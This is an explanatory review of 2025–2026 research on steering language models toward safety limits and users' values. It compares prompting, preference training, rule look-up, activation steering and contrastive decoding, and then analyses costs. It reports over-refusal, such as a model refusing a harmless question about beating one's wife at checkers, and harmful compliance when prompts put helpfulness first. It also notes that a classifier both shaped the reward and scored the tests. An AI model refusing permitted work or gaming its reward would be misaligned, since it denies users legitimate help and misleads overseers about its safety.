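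The results depended on who did the rating, though less than on how the researchers combined the ratings. Men rated the same responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's by 0.035, about a seventh of the overall reduction. Models trained on liberal raters' judgements scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' judgements scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses higher for emotional awareness, so training on their ratings probably changed the models less in this respect.

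GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated how toxic the trained models were, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. If men and women disagree about what is toxic, a single judge's ratings will match one group's more closely than the other's, so "less toxic" here partly means less toxic by GPT-4o-mini's ratings. Ali and colleagues also didn't compare the trained models with a prompted one, so their study shows that DPO can substantially reduce toxicity, but not that it does so better than an instruction.

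The training method also matters. When the aim was both to reduce toxicity and to raise emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several sampled answers to the same request against their average.

Preference training may also teach a model something that SFT does not. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) compared successive training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B. They found that general cooperativeness carried over into harmful compliance after SFT, but this effect was no longer detectable after DPO. This suggests that preference optimisation separates cooperativeness from harmful compliance, at least in this model family. Dai and Patel leave open what changed inside the model.

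### Where the protection applies

A safety prompt works only in conversations that contain it, and only if the model obeys it. Trained behaviour is there by default. Suppose a base model gives harmful help on 90% of harmful requests without a safety prompt and on 1% with one. If one application in twenty leaves the prompt out, the overall rate is

0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 1% = 5.45%,

and more than four fifths of the failures come from the few applications without the prompt. These numbers are invented, but they show why a better prompt would hardly help. The developer would need to make sure that everyone used it, which is impossible once the weights are public, since anyone can run the model with whatever prompt they like.

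Someone has to remember to add a protective prompt, whereas trained refusals are there from the start. But text in the context and later fine-tuning can each weaken those refusals. A prompt also has the practical advantage that a developer can correct it in minutes when a new kind of misuse appears.

### Looking up the rules

A system could get some of both benefits by training the model to use safety rules while keeping the rules in its context. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a document of 107 rules in 21 categories and gave the model a tool for searching it. For each request, the model first decides whether it needs to consult the rules. If so, it retrieves the relevant ones and reasons about whether they apply before answering. Otherwise, it answers directly.

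They first tried this with a prompt alone, then trained the model to do it. Training began with SFT on about 3,500 examples, some with rule lookups and some without, followed by reinforcement learning with separate rewards for two kinds of request. For a harmful request, a safe answer earned 1.5 points. For a harmless request that only sounded sensitive, a safe answer earned 0.5 and helping earned another 1.0, so an unnecessary refusal missed most of the reward. The model also lost points for using the tool incorrectly and got nothing if it invented rules it hadn't looked up.

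During this stage the model tended to consult the rules more and more. Wang and colleagues countered this by giving extra weight to whichever behaviour was rarer among the sampled answers to a request:

weight ∝ √(number of answers ÷ number that behaved the same way).

If the model looks up the rules in six of eight answers, each of those six gets a weight of about 0.85 and each of the other two about 1.46, after rescaling so that the average weight is 1. A more obvious remedy, a small penalty for looking up rules on sensitive requests, had made the model stop looking up rules altogether within 50 training steps.

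The experiment also compared prompting and training directly. Safety is the share of safe responses to harmful requests, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly turned down:

| Version | Qwen3 8B: safety | Qwen3 8B: over-refusal | Qwen3 14B: safety | Qwen3 14B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 68.9% | 5.1% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| One-sentence reminder | 84.2% | 12.7% | 88.7% | 14.4% |
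| Prompted rule look-up | 96.6% | 22.7% | 97.7% | 28.4% |
| Trained on reasoning that cites rules (STAR-1) | 91.2% | 18.9% | 92.6% | 18.8% |
| Trained rule look-up | 99.0% | 4.3% | 98.6% | 5.8% |

Adding one sentence to the system prompt made both models much safer, and prompting them to look up the rules made them safer still, without any training. Prompted look-up scored within about two points of trained look-up on safety. But each improvement in the prompt also increased refusals of harmless requests, and only training brought them back down. Training did not guarantee a low refusal rate, though. STAR-1, an earlier method that trains on reasoning containing explicit safety rules, was less safe than prompted look-up and still refused almost a fifth of harmless requests. A variant given extra harmless examples declined to explain how to beat one's wife at checkers because it connected the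 question with a rule about harassment.

The size of the improvement is uncertain for two reasons. Qwen3-Guard, a safety classifier, supplied part of the training reward and also scored the tests, so the model may have learned to produce outputs that this classifier scores well. The sensitive training requests also came from the same source as the hardest of the five over-refusal tests, where the 8B model's refusals fell from 72% to 5%. Averaged over the other four tests, the 8B model wrongly refused 2.6% of requests with no safety prompt, 5.7% with the reminder, 10.5% with the prompted look-up and 4.1% after training. The trained model still has the best combination of safety and few wrong refusals, but on these four tests it is slightly more cautious than the original.

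Keeping the rules outside the weights should also let a developer change them without retraining. But Wang and colleagues used one fixed document in their experiments, and a model trained with it might have memorised its contents. A useful experiment would test whether the model follows a rule that contradicts its training, because a system with different rules for different users would depend on that.

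### Whether people agree about what is harmful

All these tests assume that someone has correctly sorted requests into harmful and harmless. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans each rate the same 150 requests, most of them chosen to be borderline, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The raters disagreed most about requests of moderate to fairly high harm, such as a question about what academic research has documented on self-harm.

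The content of a request predicted its harm ratings far better than the rater's traits did. Signs of physical danger, crime or harm to children raised the ratings, while psychological and social harms tended to lower them. Features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed traits to interact. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, and men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones, but these traits predict very little about what a particular person will find harmful.

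His own ratings say more. The researchers put information about each person's ratings of 100 requests in GPT-4.1's prompt and had it predict their ratings of the other 50:

| In the prompt | Average error, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the raters | 26.3 |
| Everyone's average ratings of 100 requests | 25.4 |
| A value profile that GPT-4.1 wrote from the person's ratings | 23.3 |
| The person's own ratings of 100 requests | 19.6 |

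Examples of a person's own judgements reduced the error by a quarter, while average ratings barely helped. The written profile gave a bit less than half the benefit of the examples. WildGuard, a model built to classify requests as safe or unsafe, had an error of 40.3 when it gave yes-or-no answers, slightly worse than random guessing (38.6). This is because so many of these requests fall between safe and unsafe.

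An error of 20 points is still large, and few users would rate 100 requests to get even that accuracy. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.1 with the same examples (19.5), so a stronger model may not solve the problem. Some of the remaining error could come from people rating inconsistently, which no model could remove.

### Which limits everyone should share

None of these experiments tested whether the limits on a model should be the same for all its users, but both sides of that argument can cite them. People who want adjustable limits can point out that a common limit is never neutral, because it reflects the views of whoever rated the training data. Ali and colleagues' models behaved differently depending on whether the raters were men or women. If individuals differ as much as Li, Mire and colleagues found, any single threshold will be too strict for some users and too lax for others. A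 strict limit can also keep a nurse or a novelist from getting an answer to a legitimate question.

The main argument for applying the same limits to every user is that a profile describes only the user, while the harm may fall on someone else. If Ben asks for a brutal critique of his business plan, his own tolerance is a good guide because only he has to read it. If he asks for help hiding his losses from investors, his tolerance is irrelevant. People who mean harm can also switch off any limit that users control. MetaAlign, an early attempt to train models to follow priorities in the prompt, produced models that gave harmful help almost without restriction when the prompt put helpfulness first. The model may also mispredict the user's preferences. If it should refuse Ben anything he would rate above 70, and it predicts 55 with a typical error of 20, it could easily comply when it should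 refuse.

Harm to other people and severe, irreversible harm therefore seem to belong under limits that apply to all users and that training enforces by default. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly includes some rules that users cannot change. Language, tone, dark humour and frank discussion of risks that an adult chooses to take could vary with the user. It also seems reasonable to require less evidence to tighten a limit than to relax it. For example, if Anna once had a gambling problem and asks the model never to suggest a bet, misjudging how broadly to apply her request would do her very little harm.

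Serious harm to the user is the hardest case. Ben's savings are his to risk, and a model that refused to discuss the risk would be no use to him. But a person in a crisis may ask for something they would reject a week later, and the model can't tell from a profile written on a calm day whether the user is in crisis now.

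## Whether a prompted value lasts through a conversation and against the model's defaults

A value stated in the prompt can shape a model's first answer but have little influence on its tenth. Most experiments ask for only one answer, and recent models do very well at prioritizing the requested value there. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions in which two Schwartz values conflict. For example, a proposal for mass surveillance set security against self-direction. GPT-4o scored how far each answer acted on a given value, on a scale from 1 to 6.

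The researchers instructed GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone whose whole worldview follows a single supreme principle, and named one of the ten values as that principle. The named value came first in all 20 combinations of model and value. Without the instruction, GPT-5.2 had ranked power ninth and hedonism last, and Qwen3-Max had ranked hedonism ninth and power last. Two of the 20 results are uninformative because GPT-5.2 already ranked security first and Qwen3-Max already ranked universalism first.

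A milder prompt also shifted the models' answers. All ten models answered each question neutrally, then as someone who favoured the value, then as someone who favoured the opposing value. In 93 of 100 combinations, the scores fell in the expected order, with the neutral answer in the middle. The gap between the two perspectives averaged 2.46 points, ranging from 1.58 for security to 3.20 for power.

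But few people want an adviser that puts one principle above all others, and some of the models' defaults persisted despite the prompts. When a prompt invited the models to praise a value, their average verdict on power and conformity was still slightly negative. This fits the weaker match that Poole and Jahanbakhsh found for users who value self-enhancement. When a prompt invited criticism, none of the ten models gave a negative verdict on self-direction or universalism. All ten gave security a higher priority when the prompt demanded an immediate, binding choice, so Ben might get more cautious advice just by mentioning that he has to decide tonight.

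### Measuring how strongly an answer expresses a value

A ranking shows which value came first but not by how much. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, measure the strength of each value on a scale from −10 (strongly opposes) to +10 (strongly supports). Asking an LLM judge for a number directly was unreliable, since different models' ratings of the same text were up to 7.1 points apart on average. The researchers therefore had models compare texts in pairs and say which supported the value more. They assumed that

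probability of choosing text A over text B = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b),

where a and b are the two texts' strengths. They found the strengths that best explained all the comparisons, then rescaled them. On the resulting scale for benevolence, a text about rescuing people from concentration camps scores +8.5, and one about not helping an old lady up scores −7.5.

To score a new answer, a judge ranks it among five of these texts, chosen from different parts of the scale, and repeats this with two more sets. The answer gets the score that best fits the three rankings. In a comparison of the two approaches, ranking reduced the average spread between models from 7.1 points to 2.8. Each value has its own scale, so a 5 for security is not necessarily as strong as a 5 for self-direction.

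Kim and colleagues then gave ten models 500 questions, with prompts describing a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. The models fell into three groups:

| Effect of the prompt | Models |
|---|---|
| Small, especially when lowering a value | Phi-4, Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Clear when raising a value, moderate when lowering it | Qwen3 32B, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral Small 3.1 |
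| Large in both directions | Grok 4, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4 32B |

The groups don't correspond to the models' general ability. The two least steerable models, Claude and Phi-4, also behaved differently from each other. In one example, the prompt described someone who rejects the well-being of people close to them, and asked whether that person would give up a luxury to donate to charity. Claude declined to play the role, while Phi-4 suggested splitting the money. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that the model is not following the prompt.

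Prompting raised some values but had less success lowering them, including hedonism and most of the human rights in the study. It barely changed conformity in either direction. On a separate set of questions, the model's answers scored 7.1 for conformity when it was prompted to value conformity and still scored 4.7 when it was prompted to reject it. Prompting the model to reject conformity's two components, following rules and avoiding upsetting others, lowered the score to −1.7. Describing what a value involves may therefore work when naming it does not, although this made little difference for benevolence (−3.7 compared with −3.3).

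### Ten turns with a user who has values too

Kim and colleagues also tested how long the effect of a single instruction lasts. They told Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B at the start of a conversation to either strongly value or strongly reject benevolence, then asked 100 questions without repeating the instruction. Both effects faded towards neutral, and the rejection faded slightly faster.

Those questions came from a questionnaire, so no user argued with the model. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) staged ten-turn conversations in which the user also pushed for a value. Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.1 70B played the assistant, and Gemma 4 31B played the user. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, including one nearly identical to Ben's question about leaving a stable job. The other five set universalism against power, for example when a manager must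 choose between their own department and a project that benefits the whole organisation.

The researchers tested seven conditions. In one, neither the user nor the assistant had instructions to favour a value. In two, only the user pushed for a value, a different one in each. In the other four, the researchers also steered the assistant, either towards the user's value or against it. They ran every conversation five times.

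To track the assistant's values, they used a linear probe, a simple formula that converts a model's internal activations into a score for each of Schwartz's ten values. After each turn t, they calculated

A_t = score for one value − score for the opposing value,

after putting the scores on a common scale. They subtracted security from self-direction and power from universalism, because all three models favoured self-direction and universalism by default. In one sample conversation about the job, an answer saying that it depended on the user's priorities scored 0.02. A later answer, which said that failing could be a "transformative experience", scored 0.94.

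Two measures summarise each conversation:

temporal effect = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A₁₀) ÷ 10

net drift = A₁₀ − A₁

The temporal effect is the average lean over the conversation, and net drift is the change between the first and last answers. In one case, a fixed system prompt favours self-direction while the user pushes for security. Llama 70B's lean fell from 1.13 to 0.40, a net drift of −0.73. Its average was still positive even though it lost about two thirds of its initial lean, so the average alone would make the prompt look successful. Qwen started at 2.10 and fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn, and its net drift was −1.96. Llama 8B stayed between 0.55 and 0.83, with a net drift of +0.29.

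Qwen's score also fell by 0.87 when nobody pushed for either value, and by 1.18 when only the user pushed for security, so not all of its fall was a failure of the prompt.

When the assistant and user pulled in opposite directions, the average leaned towards the model's default side in 39 of 48 cases. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's bias usually determines which side prevails. But two equally strong pulls would also cancel out and leave the default unchanged, so this result doesn't show that steering had no effect.

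### Fixed prompts, reminders and activation steering

For personalisation, the most relevant case is the one in which both sides push for the same value, because a user's profile and messages will usually agree. These models leaned towards self-direction, unlike the cautious default in our example, so here it is Anna who needs the prompt to overcome the default. The table shows what happened when the user pushed for security, with and without steering the assistant the same way. Positive drift is movement away from security, and an LLM judge scored coherence from 0 to 100:

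| Steering of the assistant | Qwen3 14B: drift | Qwen3 14B: coherence | Llama 8B: drift | Llama 8B: coherence | Llama 70B: drift | Llama 70B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.18 | 80.4 | 0.09 | 93.0 | 0.03 | 93.0 |
| Fixed prompt | −0.09 | 78.5 | 1.25 | 92.8 | 0.89 | 92.9 |
| Corrective reminders | −0.39 | 81.4 | 1.04 | 93.1 | 0.92 | 92.8 |
| Activation steering | −0.06 | 25.0 | −0.48 | 28.5 | −0.14 | 79.3 |
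| Adaptive activation steering | −0.86 | 46.3 | −0.37 | 74.1 | −0.14 | 84.2 |

With a fixed prompt, both Llama models drifted far from security even though the user kept asking for it, so the first answer is a poor guide to the advice Anna would get later. This drift doesn't show that she would be better off without the prompt, because it is measured from the first answer, and a prompt that makes that answer very cautious leaves more room for later answers to become less cautious. Sometimes the lean reversed. When the prompt and the user both favoured power, Llama 8B leaned towards power at first but towards universalism by the seventh turn.

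The reminders came from a separate model, gpt-oss-20b, which checked each answer and added a mild or firm correction if it leaned the wrong way. They did little for the Llama models in the table, and Liscio and colleagues conclude that they were no better than a fixed prompt for self-direction and security. But across the 12 cases where the assistant was meant to favour security or power, average drift back towards the default side was 0.99 with a fixed prompt and 0.49 with reminders. Reminders did better in 11 of the 12, though by only 0.01 in one of them.

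Ordinary activation steering used a fixed strength, while the adaptive version reduced it when the model's activations already pointed in the intended direction. Both methods reduced drift but often made the text less readable. Under ordinary steering towards security, 74% of Qwen's sentences repeated ones from earlier turns, compared with 9% without steering. The probe gives repetitive text nearly the same score each time, so some of the apparent stability comes from repetition.

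All three models stayed fluent when steered towards self-direction, but both Llama models became less coherent when steered towards universalism, which they already favoured. Lowering the steering strength raised Llama 8B's coherence for security from 28.5 to 90.3, but the researchers had chosen the higher setting because weaker steering had no clear effect. Kim and colleagues also found that activation steering gave only limited control over Qwen3 32B. With prompts, by contrast, the text stays fluent while the value fades, so Anna may not notice.

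### What the probe can miss

The probe is only moderately accurate. Its scores correlated with existing value labels at about 0.66 overall, but only at 0.24 to 0.30 for power, which makes the results on universalism and power less certain. Liscio and colleagues trained it on separate pieces of text and did not check its scores for conversations against human judgements. A_t is a difference, so it also can't show whether a model became less cautious or more enthusiastic about independence.

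The probe reads the model's activations after the whole conversation, so its scores may partly reflect values in the user's messages. The researchers also used the same texts to train the probe and to build the directions for activation steering, which could make steering score better than a person reading the responses would rate it. They did at least measure the scores in a separate pass with steering switched off.

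Each pair of values had only five scenarios, and results varied a lot between them. The simulated user also pushed for one value more consistently than most people would. The general pattern of fading is therefore more reliable than any single figure in the table.

### Why the effect might fade

When a prompted value fades during a conversation, one likely cause is the default behaviour that developers train into the model. Training in these defaults can also make the model less steerable. If the default is strong, the prompt has to overcome it again in every answer.

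Another possible cause is that the prompt becomes a smaller part of the text. To process a token, each of a model's attention heads takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far, with weights that add up to 1. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the share that goes to a prefix, meaning anything placed before the rest of the text, as

λ = Z_prefix ÷ (Z_prefix + Z_rest),

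where each Z adds up the unscaled weights of the tokens in that part. If every token had the same weight, a 100-token profile would get 20% of the attention when the conversation was 400 tokens long, and 2.4% when it was 4,000. Real models weight tokens unequally and can give a system prompt much more than its share. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) likewise expects a prefix to have less influence when the input is long relative to it.

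This would explain the gradual fading over 100 questions better than Qwen's sudden drop after one turn. Neither Kim et al. nor Liscio et al. measured attention, so the explanation is still untested for values.

A prompt's influence may also have a structural limit. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, show that within one attention layer a prefix can take attention away from the rest of the text but can't change how the remainder is divided. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the word "savings" in Ben's question and 40% to "freedom". If a profile takes half of the attention, the words get 30% and 20%, and "savings" still gets one and a half times as much as "freedom". The layer's output becomes

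λ × (what the prefix contributes) + (1 − λ) × (the output without the prefix).

The prefix therefore shifts the output in some direction, by an amount that depends on λ. Training can change the weights that determine attention, so it can make the head attend to "freedom" first. Petrov and colleagues showed the difference with a small model trained only to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning taught it to sort them in descending order, but a trained prefix could not. They conclude that prompts can bring out or combine skills a model already has but may be unable to teach it a task that needs new patterns of attention. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian argument and also finds that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights.

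The limit on attention applies only within a layer. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* points out that a prefix in a lower layer changes what the higher layers receive, and so can change where they attend. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* found in experiments that prefixes significantly changed attention patterns in large language models. In any case, a model that can already argue for leaving a job doesn't need a new skill to advise Ben. The argument about attention suggests why a prompt might be too weak to overcome a default, but it doesn't show that prompted values must fade.

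### Strengthening the system prompt

If the problem is a weak prompt, one solution is to amplify it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, do this with contrastive decoding, which compares two sets of scores for the next token. The model computes one set with the custom system prompt and another with a standard prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then picks the token using

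custom score + α × (custom score − standard score).

A higher α gives more weight to whatever the custom prompt changed. Suppose the next token decides whether the model advises Ben to leave or stay, and the chance of "leave" is 10% with the standard prompt and 40% with his profile. The profile multiplies the odds of "leave" by 6, from 1:9 to 2:3. An α of 1 multiplies them by 6 again, to 4:1, which raises the chance to 80%. An α of 2 raises it to 96%. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, an α of 1 counts the evidence in Ben's profile twice.

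One of their tests used statements describing a persona to shift a model's answers on 32 traits, including political views, ethics and attitudes to risk. A score of 1 is the most steerable:

| Model | One statement, no amplification | One statement, α = 2 | Five statements, no amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
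| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Amplification helped every model, but adding four statements helped more. A developer who can get more information from Ben should probably try that first, especially since amplification requires access to the model's token scores and roughly doubles the computation. Combining the two worked best, with scores between 0.91 and 0.97.

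The method is most useful when a request directly opposes the default. When the prompt asked Qwen 2.5 14B to act as a student who was bad at maths, it still got 91% of the problems right, but this fell to 11% with α at 2. The same setting reduced its accuracy from 92.5% to 75.5% when the prompt asked it to act as a good student. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow explicit instructions, all five models improved with α at 1, but four of them did worse at 2 than with no amplification. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with α between 0.5 and 1.

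They did not test whether amplification prevents drift. It might help less as a conversation goes on, because it only multiplies whatever effect the prompt still has. If Ben's profile later raised the odds of "leave" by a factor of only 1.5, an α of 1 would raise the chance of "leave" to only 20%. A system could raise α over time, but that would also increase the side effects.

### Why the findings differ

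Some of the apparent disagreement between the studies arises because they measure different things. Suppose a requested value leads the others by three points in the first answer and by one point in the tenth. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues would count the prompt as working both times because the value still ranks first, even though its lead has shrunk by two thirds. They tested only isolated conflicts between two values, and acknowledge that real conversations involve more values and more turns.

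GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max are also much stronger than the three assistants in the ten-turn experiment, so they might hold a value for longer. But greater ability doesn't guarantee this. Claude 4 Sonnet was harder to steer than the much smaller Gemma 3 27B, and Llama 70B lost more of its lean towards self-direction than Llama 8B did. How developers train a model's default probably matters as much as how capable the model is.

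The defaults also vary between models. GPT-5.2 ranked security first and self-direction fourth, while Liscio and colleagues' models leaned towards self-direction. Ben might therefore need a stronger prompt on one model and Anna on another. A developer would have to test prompts in both directions on the model they plan to use and score the later answers as well as the first.

It is also unclear how much drift a developer should try to prevent. Ben may begin by asking for independence and then spend several turns discussing his daughter and the mortgage. If the advice becomes more cautious, the model may have stopped following his profile, or it may be responding to what he now cares about. A measure of drift would give the same result in both cases, but repeated reminders of his original profile would help him only in the first.

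## What each approach costs

Repeating Ben's profile during a conversation also costs money, because the model processes the added tokens each time. Prompting adds a small cost to every request, so the total grows with use. Training costs a lot at the start and little afterwards, but it has to be repeated when the preferences or the model change.

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared a fine-tuned personalised model with a prompted one. The fine-tuned model put 10 soft tokens before each request. The prompted model needed about 175 tokens for demographic details alone, and 581 when the description included a written profile, which is 17 to 58 times as many as the fine-tuned model used. People also preferred the fine-tuned model, so the researchers conclude that fine-tuning was better on both quality and efficiency. But they count only the input tokens used for personalisation, which leaves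 out the training on 68,371 ratings from 1,500 people that made the soft tokens useful.

The ratings probably cost more than the computation. For the follow-up experiment, Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, or about £10.40 per person. At that rate, 1,500 people would cost £15,600, before recruitment fees and staff time. As a rough guide to computation costs, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed a price of $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1 in November 2026. If each rating involves 150 tokens, one pass through all the ratings would cost about $256.

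Writing a profile of Ben also requires data, but only his own, whereas his soft tokens depend on a model trained on everyone's data.

### The break-even point

Let F be the fixed cost of training, m the extra tokens that a prompt adds to each query, p the price per token and N the number of queries. Training is cheaper when

F < m × p × N, or equivalently N > F ÷ (m × p).

With the 581-token profile, a million queries add 581 million tokens. On 22 November 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* listed a price of $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so the profile would cost $4,648. OpenAI's price for GPT-6.2 Astra was the same. (The 10 soft tokens would cost $80 at this price.)

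If collecting the data and training the model costs $20,000, the break-even point is about 4.3 million queries, or nearly 2,900 from each of 1,500 users. It rises to 17 million on Claude Sonnet 5.5 ($2 per million tokens) and 344 million on Claude Haiku 5.5 (10 cents). Price cuts also raise it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the previous version cost $10 per million input tokens, which would have put the break-even point at 3.4 million.

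The formula assumes that a trained model costs the same per token as the original. If a provider charges an extra $1 per million tokens and a typical query uses 1,200 tokens, the surcharge is $1,200 per million queries. That is more than the $1,162 the profile would cost on Sonnet 5.5, so training would never pay for itself.

### What prompt caching changes

A model computes intermediate results for every token in the prompt before it answers. Prompt caching stores these results for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens. Anthropic charges 25% more than the normal input price to store tokens for five minutes, and each use restarts the five minutes for free. Reading stored tokens costs much less, at 20 cents per million on Fable 5.2.

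The savings depend on how often the same person comes back within five minutes. In a conversation with five queries, the first stores the profile and the other four read it. For a million queries with a 581-token profile, the costs are:

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $4,648 | $1,162 | $58 |
| Caching, five queries per conversation | $1,255 | $337 | $19 |
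| Caching, every query reads a stored profile | $116 | $58 | $6 |

On Fable 5.2, caching raises the break-even point from 4.3 million queries to 16 million when conversations have five queries each, and to 172 million in the limiting case where every query reads a stored profile. But if each person asks only one question at a time, storing the profile raises the cost to $5,810.

A prompt that is the same for everyone gets close to the maximum savings from caching, because any user's request can keep it cached. URIAL's 1,011 tokens would cost about $8,090 per million queries on Fable 5.2 without caching and about $200 with it. Retrieved demonstrations benefit much less from caching because they change with each request. Han allowed up to 3,000 tokens of them, which would cost up to $24,000 per million queries. At that length, they also took up most of Llama 2's 4,096-token context window,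 leaving about 1,000 tokens for the answer. Newer models have much larger context windows, so price and delay now matter more than space.

Short prompts may not qualify for caching. Anthropic's minimum for Fable 5.2 is 512 tokens, so the 581-token profile qualifies but the 175-token description does not, unless other fixed text comes with it. OpenAI requires 1,024 tokens on its recent models, and points out that adding text to reach the minimum can save money. If a developer sends L tokens N times without caching, the cost is equivalent to N × L ordinary tokens. Extending the prompt to the minimum M and caching it costs

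M × (w + (N − 1) × r),

where w and r are the prices of storing and reading a token, as multiples of the normal price. For GPT-6.2 Astra, w is 1.25 and r is 0.05. Three requests with the 581-token profile cost the equivalent of 1,743 tokens without caching, and 1,382 if the developer extends the profile to 1,024 tokens. The longer prompt is therefore cheaper from the third request, and the extra text could be useful, such as examples of Ben's past choices.

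The order of the prompt also matters, because changing one word prevents reuse of everything after it. Instructions shared by all users should come first, then the user's profile, then the conversation. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's best prompts included only the values relevant to the question, which can change each time, so those values would have to come near the end. A long, stable profile can be cheaper than a short, changing one, because reading 581 stored tokens on Fable 5.2 costs about as much as processing 15 new ones.

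Caching also reduces the delay before an answer starts. OpenAI lets developers prepare the cache before the user's first question, though it doesn't guarantee that every request will use the cache or be faster.

Once a profile is in the cache, the length of the answers can affect cost more than the length of the prompt. Fable 5.2's output costs $40 per million tokens, five times as much as its input. In PRISM-X, the fine-tuned models' opening answers were on average 93 characters longer than the prompted model's. At about four characters per token, the extra length would cost $930 per million answers, eight times the cost of reading the cached profile.

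### Searching for a better prompt

Searching for the best wording of a prompt can also take a lot of computation before the prompt is used. Jiang and colleagues estimate that PICACO, which repeatedly rewrites an instruction to express several values, needs up to 1.5 million generated responses for each set of values.

Nearly all of these come from comparing instructions. In each of ten rounds, PICACO tests 30 instructions, half of them new, against ten kept responses to each of 50 sample requests, and generates ten new responses for every combination:

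30 × 50 × 10 × 10 = 150,000 responses per round.

Collecting candidates for the kept responses adds 500 per round, and responses without an instruction add 8,250 in total, which brings the count to 1,513,250 responses. One model call can return all ten responses for a combination, so the number of calls is closer to 157,000. The count excludes the evaluator's ratings.

This search looks wasteful because the ten responses depend on the instruction and the request, but not on the kept response that PICACO compares them with. A developer could generate them once for each pair of instruction and request and avoid about 90% of the total.

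Jiang and colleagues estimate that searching for an optimised instruction costs about $250 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. That is very little for an instruction that will serve a million queries, but a separate search for each of 1,500 users would cost $375,000. Stronger models are also more expensive. On Fable 5.2, the output alone would cost about $6,000 per search if responses average 100 tokens. Optimising an instruction this way therefore makes more sense for a group than for an individual.

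Searching only for the most accurate prompt tends to produce long prompts, which cost more on every request. *CRAFT* (Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) searches for a range of prompts, from short and cheap to long and accurate. In each round, one component proposes changes to improve accuracy and another proposes ways to shorten the prompt. This can produce 48 new candidates from four existing prompts, but testing is expensive, so CRAFT tests only the eight that look most likely to offer a better trade-off. It then keeps four prompts that cover different parts of the range, and the developer can compare their accuracy and cost per request before choosing one. The tests covered classification and reasoning tasks, so it is unclear how well the method would work for personal values.

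### When preferences or models change

If Ben's priorities change after his daughter is born, he can edit a sentence in his profile. The only extra computation is processing the changed part of the prompt again. Updating his soft tokens would require new ratings and more training.

People's stated preferences may change slowly, though. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier, 47% edited it, and the edits were generally small. Models change faster. By November 2026, OpenAI had marked the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 as deprecated, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* says the company regularly retires older models. A developer can copy a written profile into a new model's prompt, although the new model may respond to it differently. Soft tokens and adapters work only with the weights they were trained for, so the developer can reuse the old ratings but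 has to pay for the training again.

Some developers can't train the model they want. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users and still lists only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini for training. Existing customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Customers' trained models will keep running only until OpenAI retires the base models. The break-even calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore hypothetical for an ordinary customer.

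### Serving many preferences from one model

Han argues that prompting also makes better use of servers. A server saves work by processing requests in batches, since it can load each weight from memory once for the whole batch. If Anna and Ben have separately trained copies of a model, their requests can't share that work. The operator also has to decide in advance how many servers to give each copy, and some may sit idle while others are overloaded. With in-context alignment, a single batch can include requests with Anna's profile, Ben's profile and any others.

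This is a strong argument against a full copy of the model for each user, but a weaker one against LoRA adapters. For an input x from user i, a layer with an adapter computes

W₀x + BᵢAᵢx.

The calculation with W₀ uses the same weights for everyone, so the server can still process it as a batch. Only the adapter's calculation differs between users. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, and the thin matrices Bᵢ and Aᵢ have an inner dimension of 16, the adapter adds 131,072 weights to 16.8 million, or less than 1%. The operator needs software that can apply different adapters within a batch, and has to keep the adapters in memory or load them when users return. Merging an adapter into W₀ removes the extra calculation but prevents users with different adapters from sharing the same weights.

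P-DPO, which PRISM-X used, avoids the problem almost entirely, because users share one set of tuned weights and the server can batch their soft tokens the same way it batches written profiles. Han's argument therefore applies to training separate weights for each user, not to all training.

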